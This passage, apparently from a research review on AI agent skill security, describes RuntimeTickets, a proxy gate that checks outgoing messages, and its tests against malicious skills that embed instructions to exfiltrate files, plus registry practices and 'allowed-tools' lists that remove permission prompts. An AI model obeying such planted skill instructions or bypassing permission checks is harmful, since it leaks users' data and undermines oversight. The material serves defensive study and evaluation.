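- The effect boundary is a proxy, a program that all outgoing connections have to pass through.

A language model reads the task, the grant and SKILL.md, and proposes a ticket, which is a set of conditions for this task and this version of the skill. Ordinary code then checks that the ticket stays within the grant, and that it would allow a correct delivery but refuse a wrong file or recipient. After these checks, the ticket cannot change.

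During the run, a gate applies the ticket to every message e without consulting a language model. In the standard ticket, all three conditions must hold:

r(e) = s,  c(x(e)) = true,  n(ρ) + n(e) ≤ L.

Here, r(e) is the message's recipient and s is the recipient named in the contract. The function c tests the message's contents, x(e). The amount the gate has already allowed is n(ρ), the amount in this message is n(e), and the limit is L. If a condition fails, the gate refuses the message. If the gate cannot check a condition, for example because the contents are encrypted, it holds the message back.

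A skill meant to send one finished report to a client might also contain a malicious instruction to send the client a password file. A list of permitted addresses would allow both messages because they have the same, correct recipient. RuntimeTickets would refuse the password file because it is not a valid report. If the report had already been sent, sending the file would also exceed the limit of one message.

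Malicious text in SKILL.md might mislead the model that proposes the ticket, but it cannot add a destination to the grant, because a ticket can only narrow what the host already allows.

### Malicious skills and their benign twins

Gao and colleagues tested this with 60 pairs of skills from existing datasets, 48 from *Skill-Inject* and 12 from *MalSkillBench*. Each malicious skill had a benign twin that received the same task. In the *Skill-Inject* pairs, the twins differed only by the malicious instruction and sometimes a helper script. This design shows whether a protection can stop an attack without also stopping the benign twin.

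The run-time test used only pairs in which the harm was an outgoing message and an agent had attempted the attack in a trial without protection. Two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, ran the skills with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6:

| Protection | Attempted attacks that got through | All attack runs in which data got out | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.5% | 0% |
| List of permitted destinations | 75.0% | 15.8% | 5.7% |
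| RuntimeTickets | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column is the real test of the gate, because in most runs the agent never tried to send anything malicious. The published percentages and significance tests imply that agents attempted only seven or eight attacks under RuntimeTickets. With so few attempts, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 30%. When each pair of skills is counted once, the gate's advantage over the list of destinations is not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The true rate of blocked benign runs could be as high as 9.2%.

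The researchers deliberately made the test of the destination list hard by including stand-ins for the two addresses that the attacks used most often. The 75% figure therefore applies to attackers who send data through a service that the host already permits. A list would do better against attackers who use an unfamiliar server.

In a smaller test on Claude Code, data leaked in 22.2% of attack runs with SkillGuard, 33.3% without protection and none with RuntimeTickets. SkillGuard classified the commands as ordinary shell use and allowed them. As in its own evaluation, SkillGuard automatically approved actions that would normally need the user's approval.

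RuntimeTickets did not noticeably interfere with legitimate work. Agents delivered the correct result in 68.4% of benign runs with it and 66.7% without it. However, the tasks suited the system, since each had a fixed deliverable that a program could check. The host supplied the recipient, the file test and the limit, so the language model mainly had to link those conditions to lines in SKILL.md. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could write good conditions for a vague request, such as "research this company and contact anyone useful".

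Encryption could make the system less practical. The legitimate deliveries in the test were unencrypted so that the gate could read them, but most internet traffic is encrypted. A host would have to decrypt outgoing messages at the proxy or accept that the gate would hold back many legitimate ones.

The run-time results also do not cover harm that stays on the computer. The 60 pairs included skills that delete files, loosen access rights or disable safety checks, but the researchers tested these only with scanners. Hidden triggers should make no difference to the gate, because it checks every message regardless of what caused it, but the study did not include the published backdoor attacks.

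RuntimeTickets also records each run so that investigators can check it later. Gao and colleagues reproduced all 3,009 gate decisions from these records. In 8,400 tests with altered, shortened or swapped records, the software never wrongly confirmed that a skill had kept to its ticket. The records would help a company trace an incident, provided the attacker had not obtained the keys that protect them.

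### Why biased selection remains

Signatures, permissions and run-time checks do not change an agent's preference for a well-worded description. If a harmless skill gains users through an optimised description, as in MetaCascade, its signature is valid, it uses only the permissions it needs, and no message goes to the wrong place.

These protections can still reduce the damage if the publisher later adds a payload. They do little against a skill such as money-radar, which earned commissions by recommending products, because giving recommendations was its advertised purpose.

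Only measures that affect which skill an agent chooses can address biased selection. Reranking is one, though it had little effect on MetaCascade. A registry could also show agents a skill's profile, so they could prefer the less powerful of two similar skills. Neither Pandey and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues tested whether capability information changes what agents choose.

### What registries and developers have adopted

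According to Bhardwaj, in February 2026 OpenClaw required no formal review, signature or declaration of capabilities before a skill was published. ClawHub now runs automated checks, including VirusTotal's, and blocks skills rated malicious. Pandey and colleagues, who scanned ClawHub's skills in July and August, found no mention in its documentation of a mandatory review before publication. ClawHub's minimum account age slows mass uploads but does not establish who the publisher is.

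Pandey and colleagues report that the documentation for skillsmp.com describes automated scanning at installation, but Yang, Ying and colleagues reported that the site had no scanner. Skills.sh displays scan results, but the GitHub files behind a listing can change after a scan, as they did in the Paperclip campaign. Vercel and GitHub removed the campaign's skills after Zenity reported them.

Claude Code's permission prompts protect users less when a skill has an `allowed-tools` list, because the list removes prompts for the tools it names. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2026, as cited by Pandey and colleagues, the list applies only during the turn in which the skill is invoked. Of the 770 skills with such a list, 304 removed prompts for tools that they did not appear to need.

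Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all let an outside program check an action before the agent carries it out. Pan and colleagues used this feature to add SkillGuard without modifying the agents. A company could enforce its own permissions the same way, without waiting for registries to require them.
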